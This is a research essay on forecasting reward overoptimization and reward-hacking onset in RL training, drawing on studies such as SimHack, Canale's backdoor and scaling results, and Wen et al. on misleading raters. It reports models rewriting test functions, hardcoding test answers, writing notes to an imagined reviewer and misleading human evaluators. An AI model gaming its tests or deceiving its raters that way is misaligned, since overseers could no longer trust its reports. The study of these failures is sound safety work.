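A developer can date a forecast without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly make a different file that matches it. The developer writes the forecast in a file, adds a long random number, and posts the file's hash somewhere that gives it a public date. After the run, the developer releases the file, and anyone can recompute the hash to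 check that the file hasn't changed.

The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents. If the location is a whole number of nats up to 500 and the height is at most 4, given to two decimal places, there are only about 200,000 possible forecasts. Without the random number, a computer could hash all of them in under a second and find the match.

The developer could hash the forecast, the measurement plan and the recipe separately, then reveal the first two and keep the recipe secret. An outside auditor could read the recipe in confidence and confirm that the run followed it. Publishing the forecast would reveal little, because it needs only the peak's divergence and its height in standard deviations.

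A developer could still file ten different sealed forecasts and open only the one that came true. The record therefore needs to identify the run publicly, allow only one primary forecast per run, and set a date by which the developer will open that forecast whatever the result. The auditor should also confirm that the run had not approached the peak by the filing date, since the hash proves only that the file existed by then.

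### Scoring the result

Suppose the target run peaks at 70 nats with a height of 2.68.

| Forecast | Location | Height | Share of peak gold reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 55 nats | 2.46 | 0.7% |
| Rival | 41 nats | 2.24 | 3.0% |

The formula passes every test. The rival fails the tests of the peak's location and height, but it still loses less than 5% of the peak gold reward. A developer might reasonably conclude that copying the reference runs is good enough for choosing a stopping point. The formula's own small loss is weak evidence for the formula unless the rival's loss is clearly larger.

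The intervals need a score too, or a forecaster could avoid being wrong by making them very wide. A standard score for an 80% interval is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. If the peak is at 70 nats and KL is measured on a logarithmic scale, the interval from 37 to 80 nats scores 0.77. An interval from 50 to 60 scores 1.7 because it misses the peak, and one from 20 to 150 scores 2.0 because it is so wide.

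Testing whether 80% intervals contain the true value 80% of the time requires more than one run. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports this kind of test for a neural network that forecasts benchmark accuracy. The range between the network's 10th and 90th percentile forecasts contained 74.9% of outcomes, against the intended 80%. For peaks, even 20 forecasts would be useful. If the intervals were accurate and the runs independent, 12 or fewer of the 20 intervals would contain the true peak only about 3% of the time.

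### Forecasts of pre-training

The best-known early example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here L is the loss, C is compute, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on an internal code dataset shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and the forecast closely matched the actual loss.

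OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. OpenAI registered the forecasts before training ended, using only information from before the run. They were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

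That miss is a useful warning because small models succeed most often on the easiest problems. A trend can also change direction. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the decline. OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts before future large runs and hoped others would do the same. Outsiders can't check when OpenAI made its GPT-4 forecasts, because it published them with the results.

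Marin, an open project run by the non-profit Open Athena, makes its forecasts in public. Its Delphi models range from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOPs) of training compute. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's page on one of these models, a preregistered forecast of the largest run's final loss, based on runs with 300 times less compute, was within 0.2% of the result. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the final loss of a later model with 129 billion parameters was within 1% of its registered forecast.

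These extrapolations are impressive, but stating an error as a percentage of the total loss can make it look smaller than it is. If loss falls from 2.5 in the largest fitted run to 2.3 in the target run (invented figures), an error of 0.2% of the loss is about 2% of the improvement. Pre-training loss also has no peak to locate. Marin's forecasts concern pre-training because the project has concentrated on that stage since 2024 (Feuer, 2026, *Post-Training in the Open*).

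On the benchmarks Delphi forecasts, accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs, even while the model assigns steadily higher probability to correct answers. Marin therefore forecasts the probabilities first and then converts them to accuracy. For the same reason, a gold measure with graded scores would probably be easier to extrapolate than one that gives only pass or fail.

### Canale's preregistered study of safety training

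Jeremy Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, published in October 2026, applies preregistration to safety training across model sizes. It doesn't measure reward model overoptimization. It measures the burden of correcting a behaviour, meaning the training needed to reduce it to a fixed target, and models that burden as

B(N) = aN^γ

where N is the number of parameters. If γ is below 1, the compute needed for the correction grows more slowly than the model. Canale fixed a margin of 0.1 in advance. The study classes a behaviour as "scaling helps" only if the whole confidence interval for γ is below 0.9, and as "alignment debt" only if the whole interval is above 1.1. An interval between those limits means that the correction keeps pace with model size, and anything else is undetermined.

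The main experiment used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Canale trained small add-on modules, leaving the original weights frozen, and recorded how many examples each model needed to reach the target and still meet it at the next checkpoint. General knowledge scores could fall by no more than two points. Each size had three seeds except the largest, which had one. The 67 runs took 68 GPU-hours.

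| Behaviour to correct | γ | Interval used for the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers to factual questions | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor | Not estimable when the trigger is unknown | – | Undetermined |

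The backdoor made a model give a hostile reply whenever a prompt contained a trigger. When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size tested, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Without that knowledge, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. The results at those four sizes show only that the burden is above 4,096 examples, so they can't determine γ.

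The result for agreement with users shows the risk of relying on one run at the target size. A fit without the 72-billion-parameter model predicted a much smaller burden than that model's single run needed, which looked like a sharp break in the trend. Canale then ran two more seeds at that size, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples, as the fit had predicted. With all three seeds, γ is 0.83, but the verdict is still undetermined because the interval extends to 1.15. Canale reports the extra seeds as a deviation from the registered plan. Without the registration, readers couldn't tell that the seeds were added after a surprising result.

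A registered rule's verdict still needs interpretation. Larger models started with fewer false answers, so they had less to correct. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own starting rate, γ for false answers rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined. A preregistered replication on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters again gave the verdict "scaling helps" for false answers and risky preferences, but the verdict on risky preferences depended on the smallest model.

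Canale also proves that small models can give too low an exponent when several power laws add up. Let the total burden be a sum of positive terms a_iN^γ_i. Its local exponent, the slope on a log-log plot, is the average of the γ_i weighted by each term's share of the total. As N grows, terms with larger exponents gain share, so the average rises with log N at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents, which is never negative. A straight line fitted to small models on that plot must therefore underestimate the burden of every larger model, unless all the exponents are equal.

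As an invented example, suppose the burden is N^0.5 + 0.01N^1.5, with N in billions of parameters. Between 1 and 10 billion parameters, the second term adds little, and the log-log slope is 0.54. Extending that slope to 1,000 billion parameters gives a burden of 41, but the true value is 348.

Something similar could happen to gold reward if different flaws in the proxy cause losses that follow power laws with different exponents. The flaws that matter most in a large run would then have little effect in small ones. The proof does not apply directly to α and β, which followed roughly logarithmic trends in 2022. Canale also notes that problems that level off or vanish with scale can produce the opposite error. A developer can look for either error by refitting the reference runs without the smallest sizes. In Canale's data, γ for false answers rises from −0.05 to 0.63 when the fit starts at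 7 billion parameters. A similar change in β would be a reason to widen the forecast.

### When the recipe changes during the run

Developers may object that a forecast made before a large run soon describes a recipe they no longer use. For example, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of how Marin's largest model would score on the Paloma benchmark, based on runs 300 times smaller. The team expected to keep improving the model during training, so it described the forecast as a lower bound on performance. The loss curve in Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) marks five changes during the run, including two to the data mix and two to the length of text the model could process.

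A lower bound is reasonable for a benchmark score, but it makes the test one-sided, because a score far above the bound would not count against the forecast. A lower bound is less suitable for the location of a peak, because neither an earlier nor a later peak is simply an improvement.

It is better for the developer to make conditional predictions, listing likely changes in the sealed record with a forecast for each. For example, if the KL penalty increases, the 2022 results imply that the peak stays at 55 nats, although the run may take longer to reach it or never reach it. If the developer replaces the reward model at d = 5, the 2022 formula for successive reward models adds a new curve from that point. With the same α and β, the new peak is at d = 5 + 7.4 = 12.4, or about 153 nats. The outcome would also test the formula's assumption that distances add.

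No list will cover every change, so when an unlisted one occurs, the developer can score the gold curve up to that point and file a new forecast for the rest of the run. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, find that researchers can estimate a model's final pre-training loss about a third of the way through training. Something similar may work for gold reward. Dividing the reinforcement learning formula by d gives R/d = α − β log d, so a plot of R/d against log d for early gold scores from the target run should be a straight line. The new forecast needs its own record and score, because it uses data the original did not have. Developers should also publish how many forecasts they abandoned after a change. Otherwise, they could escape a failing forecast by altering the recipe.

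### Training a side branch past the peak

A second objection is that developers try to stop before quality falls, so a successful run may never reach the peak. Such a run still provides some evidence, because the gold reward where it stops depends on α/β. With α = 1, a run that stops at 25 nats should have a gold reward of 2.32 if α/β is 3 and 2.56 if it is 3.3. But these values assume that the curve keeps its form, and a run that stops at 25 nats can't reveal a collapse at 40. It gives only a lower limit on the peak's location, much as Canale's unsuccessful backdoor runs gave only a lower limit on the burden.

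To find the peak, the developer can save a copy of the policy when the main run stops and continue training the copy under the same recipe. Users never receive this copy. Its training should continue far enough to show a clear fall even if the peak comes late. In the example, the upper end of the 80% interval is 80 nats, or d = 9. If the peak is there, the formula puts gold reward 5% below its maximum at about d = 12. If the main run stopped at d = 5 and d grows in proportion to steps, as it roughly did in 2022, the copy's further training needs 1.4 times as many steps as the main run.

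Xiaomi reported a cost of $2.6 million for its larger model's reinforcement learning. Based on that figure, such a branch would cost about $3.6 million, more than the run it extends. Few developers would pay that for every model. They could instead branch from a mid-sized model whose peak the smaller reference runs had already predicted, and keep the full-size branch for an occasional test. A strong KL penalty could also prevent the branch from reaching d = 12. Removing the penalty would change the recipe, so the record should include a conditional forecast for a branch without it.

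Side branches also help when the recipe changes. A copy saved just before the change can continue under the original recipe to test the original forecast, while the main run uses the new recipe. This copy is especially important if the recipe was changed because gold reward was falling. Without it, the evidence would exclude the runs in which the forecast was about to fail.

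## Can the onset of an abrupt exploit be predicted?

On coding and agent tasks, one exploit can abruptly take over a run, so a developer may learn more from a forecast of when that happens than from the peak of a smooth gold curve. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, October 2026) forecasts this onset before the run begins, defining it as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts hack.

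The forecast gives a probability for each possible onset step, because runs that differ only in their random seeds reach onset at different steps. The starting rate of hacking does not by itself determine when onset occurs. Prime Intellect found that planted words generally spread sooner if they were more common before training, but Deng and colleagues found policies that hacked more at the start yet reached onset later. Changing the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem or the learning rate also changed when onset occurred.

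Some exploits have a clearer onset than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model against an AI judge with a planted bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. They dated each onset under 12 pairs of thresholds. In five of the six settings where hacking emerged, the earliest and latest dates were at most 46 steps apart. In the sixth, where the bias favoured a rigid output format, they were 142 steps apart. A curve probably describes such a gradual change better than a single date does.

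### How SimHack simulates a run

Deng and colleagues used programming problems from the practice site LeetCode in two environments, each with a different loophole. In the first, a model can rewrite the function that tests its code, as in Wu and Tang's experiments. In the second, the prompt shows a few example tests, and a model can hardcode the answers to them. Each attempt is labeled "correct", "hacking" or "other", and most attempts labeled "other" are ordinary failures.

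SimHack tracks only the probabilities of these three outcomes on each training problem, rather than the policy's billions of weights. The starting probabilities come from sampling the target policy before any reinforcement learning. At each simulated step, SimHack takes the problems scheduled in the target recipe and draws a random outcome for every attempt. It then weights the outcomes by reward, as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities.

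The update works on the logarithm of the ratio between hacking and other outcomes. Training adds an offset Δ to the starting value of this logarithm, and in simplified form each step changes the offset to

Δ + η(AΔ + b)

where η follows the learning rate. The term b is the direct push from the outcomes just drawn, and A strengthens or weakens a tendency that has already built up. If a policy starts with one hack for every thousand other outcomes, the logarithm is −6.9, so hacks become as common as other outcomes once the offset reaches 6.9. A second offset tracks correct answers in the same way.

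Both A and b depend on the outcomes for every problem in the step, so a hack rewarded on one problem can make hacking more likely on the others. Each problem has two short lists of learned numbers, one for how it influences other problems and one for how it responds to them. Deng and colleagues choose the numbers that make the outcomes recorded in the reference runs most probable, then keep them fixed. Running the simulation 100 times for a new recipe gives the forecast distribution of onset dates.

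### The test on eight larger recipes

The full dataset contains 325 runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters. It covers 33 recipes and more than 19 million attempts, and took about 9,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model on a single recipe. They then forecast onset for eight recipes on the larger model and compared the forecasts with ten real runs of each. The baseline forecast was the median onset of five real runs of the target recipe.

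| Target recipe | SimHack's error in median onset | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 attempts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 attempts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
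| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The first row probably reflects the scoring rule, which uses a run's final step as its onset if the run never reaches onset. Both methods therefore get zero error if almost no run, real or simulated, reaches onset. Without that row, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. SimHack also ranked the recipes by risk fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the baseline. With only eight recipes, the 95% interval around 0.85 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.97.

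Five real runs of the target recipe predict onset worse than a simulation does because onset varies a lot between seeds. If onset dates are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the median of five runs has a standard error of about 0.54σ. SimHack takes its median from 100 simulated runs, so random variation between runs hardly affects that median.

The way the researchers split the data also raises the baseline's error. For each recipe, they used five of the ten real runs as the baseline and scored both methods against the other five. When one half happens to be early, the other tends to be late. If they had compared means instead of medians, a forecast at the average of all ten runs would have had exactly half the baseline's error. SimHack's error was 48% of the baseline's, so its forecasts were about as good as knowing the middle of all ten real runs. That is impressive for a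 simulator fitted to a smaller model, but it doesn't mean simulation is more informative than a larger number of real runs.

A cautious developer cares more about an early onset than a typical one. Deng and colleagues therefore also scored forecasts of the 20th percentile, the date by which 20% of runs have begun the exploit, and penalized forecasts that were too late four times as heavily as those that were too early. SimHack's loss on these forecasts was only slightly lower than the baseline's (0.079 against 0.083), and it was higher on three of the eight recipes.

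The forecasts were still useful for choosing a recipe. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to pick four problem orders they had designed to delay hacking, then trained the larger model on them. Onset came 96.6% later on average than under four standard orders. One standard order, easy problems first, is common practice but led to early onset, perhaps because it leaves the hard problems until late in the run, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit.

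The ten reference runs used about 133 GPU-hours, excluding the initial sampling. That is less than three runs of the larger model at 49 GPU-hours each. Sampling 1,024 attempts for each of 992 problems produces about a million attempts, roughly 20 times as many as a 200-step training run at the default settings. A developer has to do this only once for each starting policy, but for a frontier model it could easily become the largest use of compute.

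### What a larger test would have to change

The 4-billion-parameter policy is nearly seven times the size of the 0.6-billion-parameter one, while Xiaomi's larger model is about 250 times the size of the 4-billion-parameter policy. SimHack lets the two policy sizes start from different probabilities but assumes that they respond to training in the same way. Researchers could check this assumption by fitting the simulator separately at several sizes. If A and b change with size, researchers would have to extrapolate that change, much as the 2022 formulas require a trend in β.

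All the target recipes also draw on the same pool of problems as the reference runs. SimHack requires this because it learns values for each individual problem and has none for a new one. A larger test would need a model that predicts these values from a problem's text, and would score the forecasts on problems withheld from the fit. GPTfluence, a simulator of training loss that Deng and colleagues cite, already handles new examples.

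Both loopholes were known in advance, and the researchers refitted SimHack for the second, using five small runs to forecast five larger ones. They don't report using a simulator fitted to one loophole to forecast the other. A direct test would leave out each loophole in turn and forecast it from the rest, which would require far more than two loopholes.

The need for a working detector is the hardest condition to relax. Deng and colleagues could label every attempt because they had hidden tests and knew what the hacks looked like. Developers of frontier models often lack these advantages. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In a later check, Anthropic flagged more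 than 10% of its production environments for problems that included reward hacking, and it acknowledges that some flawed environments escape detection.

An imperfect detector shifts the measured onset. If a share h of attempts hack, and the detector catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, it reports a hacking rate of

sh + f(1 − h)

With s = 0.6 and f = 0.02, the reported rate reaches 50% only when 83% of attempts hack. A detector that catches fewer than half of all hacks and raises no false alarms would never report an onset. Researchers could correct for this by having experts check a random sample of attempts at each checkpoint to re-estimate s and f. One estimate at the start would not be enough, because the hacks may change during training.

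### Warning signs during the run

A developer could update the forecast during training if some indicator rose before hacking did. Wang and colleagues found such an indicator in the first 60 steps, before hacking began in any of their runs. They divided the odds that a successful answer showed the biased feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. Hacking began at steps 460 and 478 where this ratio was below 0.6, and between steps 68 and 116 where it was above 0.9. Presumably, when a feature often appears in successful answers, training reinforces it along with them. The pattern is based on six settings and excludes two in which hacking never emerged.

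In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (June 2026), Beigi, Jin and Huang tested whether a model's knowledge of the gap between proxy and gold reward predicts later hacking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with incomplete tests as the proxy reward and complete tests as the gold reward. The incomplete tests had three known exploits. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same set of programs, which passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones. They asked it whether each program solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass without being correct. Two AI judges graded the replies from 0 to 5. The knowledge score is the share of programs for which the model got at least 4 on all three questions.

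The knowledge score passed 0.35 near step 124, and the onset of hacking came near step 164. Beigi and colleagues define onset as a hacking rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations. The score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate showed. Checkpoints with under 5% hacking but a high score averaged 37% hacking 20 steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints with 15–30% hacking but a low score. However, the researchers picked the 0.35 threshold after seeing these runs, so the 40-step lead still needs to be tested on new ones.

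A model's current behaviour can be misleading. In the same experiment, after hacking had taken hold, the researchers switched a copy of the model to the gold reward for 80 steps. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the knowledge score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed tests, hacking returned to its onset level in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A forecast based only on the 3% rate would have missed how quickly hacking returned. A low hacking rate may similarly mislead developers who patch an environment mid-run if another loophole remains.

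Stopping training at onset would also have been too late. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, more than 60 steps before onset, and eventually fell to 12%. Between the peak and onset, the model wrote more programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. These programs aren't hacks under the study's definition, but they lower the gold reward. A developer who could predict onset perfectly would therefore still need to predict the peak.

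### Estimating very small hacking probabilities

If developers could measure an exploit's probability while it was still tiny, they could compare it with the number of attempts in the planned run. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to do this with importance sampling, which makes a rare event common and then corrects for the change. The researchers trained a copy of the model to exploit coding problems, then had the original model continue from the opening words of the copy's reasoning. They weighted each successful exploit by p/q, where p and q are the probabilities that the original and the copy, respectively, would write that opening.

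The early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. Over a run of 60 million attempts, that is the difference between 0.2 expected exploits and about 17,000. The method failed because it looked for deliberate exploits, and most early ones seemed accidental. At one early checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits (62.5%) came from reasoning with no exploit-related words. A low estimate from this method is therefore no evidence that a run is safe.

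The trend in the estimates was more useful. From the first two or three checkpoints, it perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit later became common from ten in which it did not. EleutherAI points out that this was an easy test, because eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data. The models also learned by imitating examples, so the method has yet to be tried on reinforcement learning.

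Another approach uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maximums. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely a model is to misbehave on each of a limited set of prompts, then extrapolates to the worst prompt in a much larger set. It assumes that the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability follows a power law in the number of prompts. In an invented example, the probability of misbehavior is e^−16 on the worst of 100 prompts and e^−8 on the worst of 10,000, so the forecast for the worst of a million is e^−4, or 1.8%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same theory to forecast risk on unseen prompts. Both methods assume a fixed model, so they could supply SimHack's starting probabilities but could not predict the effects of training.

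### When a small run shows no hacking

If a small run shows no hacking, the loophole may be harmless, the policy may be unable to find it, the policy could find it but rarely tries, or the run may have been too short. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, for example, tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The models were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

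A follow-up suggests that lack of ability was not the obstacle. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on examples of some exploits and tested them on others. When asked to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen under 5%.

Whether Qwen and GPT-OSS models hack depends on the setup, so Qwen models can't be assumed to be safe reference models. Deng and colleagues' Qwen3 models hacked readily in a different coding environment. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models on documents describing three exploits, then ran reinforcement learning with no hints in the prompt (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt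 described the exploits instead, all four learned to hack under most settings, even though the prompt asked them not to.

Model size can produce the same ambiguity. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, the final hacking rate was 8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 48% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 65% for a 14-billion-parameter model. A developer whose reference runs stopped at 1.5 billion parameters would have seen little hacking. The smallest model's knowledge score was also low, at 0.10, which suggests it had not learned how the exploits worked.

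For every reference run without hacking, researchers should run a control in which they ask the same policy to exploit the loophole. If the policy succeeds when asked, the original run provides little evidence about a larger policy, which may try more often. If it fails, a more capable policy may still succeed, so the run again provides little evidence. The fit should treat a 200-step run without hacking as evidence that onset comes after step 200, not as an onset at step 200.

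### A forecast for loopholes nobody has shown the forecaster

The deciding experiment would test whether forecasters can use small runs to predict when an exploit will begin in a much larger run with unfamiliar loopholes. One team would build 24 coding environments, each with a different loophole, and give 12 of them to a second team, the forecasters, who could train policies of up to 4 billion parameters on them. The target runs would train a 32-billion-parameter policy on all 24 environments, with two seeds each. Another 12 target runs would use environments without a loophole, so that always predicting hacking would lower a forecaster's score.

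For the unfamiliar environments, the forecasters would receive only the problems and the number of starting attempts that passed the flawed tests but failed hidden ones. They would not learn how those attempts passed. The hidden tests would also determine when onset occurred, so the result would not depend on a detector built for particular tricks. Before the target runs began, the forecasters would seal a probability for onset in each 20-step interval and for no onset by the end.

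A suitable score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. If SimHack gives 30% to the correct interval and a rival gives 10%, SimHack scores 1.1 points higher on that run. One rival would copy the onset dates from the reference runs, and another would use only the starting hacking rate. The teams should also record when the first successful hack occurs, because a forecaster may predict how fast an exploit spreads but fail to predict when the policy discovers it. If SimHack beat its rivals only on the 12 familiar loopholes, developers could use it to manage exploits they already know about, but not to reliably predict when a new one will first appear.

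If compute rises in proportion to policy size, the 60 target runs would take about 23,500 GPU-hours. Reference runs and initial sampling at 64 attempts per problem might bring the total to just under 40,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $60,000 to $120,000 at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. A university group with a grant could afford that.

Loopholes that researchers plant may be easier to find than those that developers leave by accident. Anthropic has already trained an Opus-sized model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. The company could give forecasters results from small runs in half of those environments and ask them to predict when exploits begin in the other half.

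## Can human judgment serve as the gold measure late in a long run?

Scoring any forecast of a gold curve, its peak or an exploit's onset requires a gold measure. On tasks without hidden tests, most experiments use a gold reward model, but such a model can't show whether people would still find the answers better late in a long run.

Reward models make some of the same mistakes. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split Anthropic's human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower. This gap reveals errors that only the training model makes, not errors that both models make, so the researchers did not consider the test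 conclusive. Their reward models did share at least one error. They strongly preferred a fluent reply with subtle mistakes to a reply that admitted ignorance about US presidential elections.

The other problem is that human labels can differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. People gave the misleading labels in that case, so replacing the gold model with human raters doesn't automatically solve this problem.

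### Early studies with human raters

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. To see how far they could optimize against a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters, they trained several policies against it with different KL penalties. Three of these policies diverged from the starting model by 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats, and a much more heavily optimized one diverged by 250. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the people who wrote the posts.

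Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preference fell below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the summaries got worse as reward increased. Human preference therefore rose and fell in the same way as gold-model scores did in later experiments. But each data point came from a separate policy, and the researchers did not fit a formula to the human ratings.

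Bai and colleagues followed a single 52-billion-parameter policy through training. Crowdworkers chatted with two snapshots at once and chose the better reply at each turn, and the researchers converted the wins into Elo ratings. The ratings rose considerably, but by much less than the reward model predicted. The study's well-known, roughly linear relation between reward and √KL uses the reward model's score rather than the human ratings, so it describes the proxy curve.

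Much of the gap between predicted and actual ratings arose because the two were based on different conversations. The reward model scored single replies to conversations that other models had written, while the crowdworkers judged their whole conversations with the snapshots. When the reward model scored the crowdworkers' own conversations, its predictions came much closer to their ratings. An evaluation should therefore measure proxy and gold reward on the same answers, because otherwise a change of prompts may look like overoptimization.

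### Designing a late-run evaluation

The prompts should be new to both the policy and the reward model, and raters should not know which checkpoint wrote an answer. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), the researchers randomized the positions of the models' replies and slowed every model to the speed of the slowest to help hide each model's identity.

Length is harder to hide, because optimized policies often write longer answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length with a regression on the log of the two summaries' length ratio, which lowered the preference for their models by about 5 percentage points. A longer answer can also be better, so researchers should report win rates with and without the adjustment.

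Raters would compare every checkpoint with one reference checkpoint, saved near the predicted peak. Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it would require adding up many small differences, and human preferences may not add up consistently. The starting policy is also a poor reference, because if late checkpoints beat it 95% of the time, detecting a given change in the log odds of winning takes about five times as many comparisons as it does near 50%. Most of the checkpoints should come after the predicted peak, where the candidate curves differ most. Raters should also compare pairs of samples from the reference checkpoint to check for position bias, since those votes should split evenly.

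Raters' standards can drift over a long project. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by including comparisons between their baseline model and the human-written summaries in most batches. A late-run evaluation could also mix all checkpoints within each batch, so any drift affects them equally. Some disagreement comes from items on which raters have no firm opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content received ratings across the whole scale, and it recommends retests to identify such items.

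Human labels can serve as the gold measure only if they never enter training. Each new reward model in the 2020 project learned from all the labels collected so far, including judgments of policies optimized against the previous reward model. This is a sensible way to improve a reward model, but it makes the gold measure part of the proxy. Using the labels to choose between training recipes would also put optimization pressure on them, so the researchers should keep them sealed until the run ends.

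### The number of comparisons

If p is the true win rate, a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50% with about

n = (0.98 + 0.84√(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

comparisons. That is about 4,900 for a win rate of 52% and 780 for 55%. The table multiplies these by 12 checkpoints and three seeds. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid raters up to $3 for a three-minute judgment about a text and up to $9 for a ten-minute judgment about a program, which gives a rough price range.

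| True win rate | Comparisons per checkpoint | Total comparisons | Cost at $3 each | Cost at $9 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 28,080 | $84,000 | $253,000 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 176,400 | $529,000 | $1.6 million |

A single large run with 12 checkpoints would need 58,800 comparisons at the finer resolution, which would cost $176,000 at $3 each. That is about 7% of what Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model. Doing the same for all 64 runs of the sweep described earlier would cost $11 million. Human ratings are therefore affordable for a target run and a few reference runs, but the rest of a sweep would need a cheaper measure.

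Even with 4,900 comparisons, researchers can't detect a decline as soon as it begins. In the earlier invented example, gold reward peaks at 2.46 at 55 nats. If the standard assumption about reward model scores and preferences also holds for gold reward, the win rate against the peak checkpoint falls to 48% only at about 88 nats, and to 45% at about 112. A side branch trained past the peak would have to reach at least 88 nats for the decline to be detectable. Fitting one curve to all the checkpoints would locate the peak with fewer labels, but only if the curve has the right form.

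Careless or uncertain raters raise the cost further. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a true win rate of 54% looks like 52%, and detecting it takes four times as many comparisons. Collecting several labels for each comparison is an inefficient solution. In the 2020 project, a single label agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and the majority of three labels 77%. This increased the margin over chance by a factor of 1.23, which is equivalent to collecting about 1.5 times as many single labels but costs three times as much. It is better to spend the money on new prompts, which also keep the comparisons independent.

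### Raters misled by the policy

More labels reduce random error, but they don't help if the policy has learned to make wrong answers look right. Wen and colleagues tested this. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. One reward model for the reading task learned from human verdicts on such arguments, and another from general chat preferences. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that human raters mostly rely on a few simple tests.

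The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering students. They judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which model had written them.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Overall error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human verdicts | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
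| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

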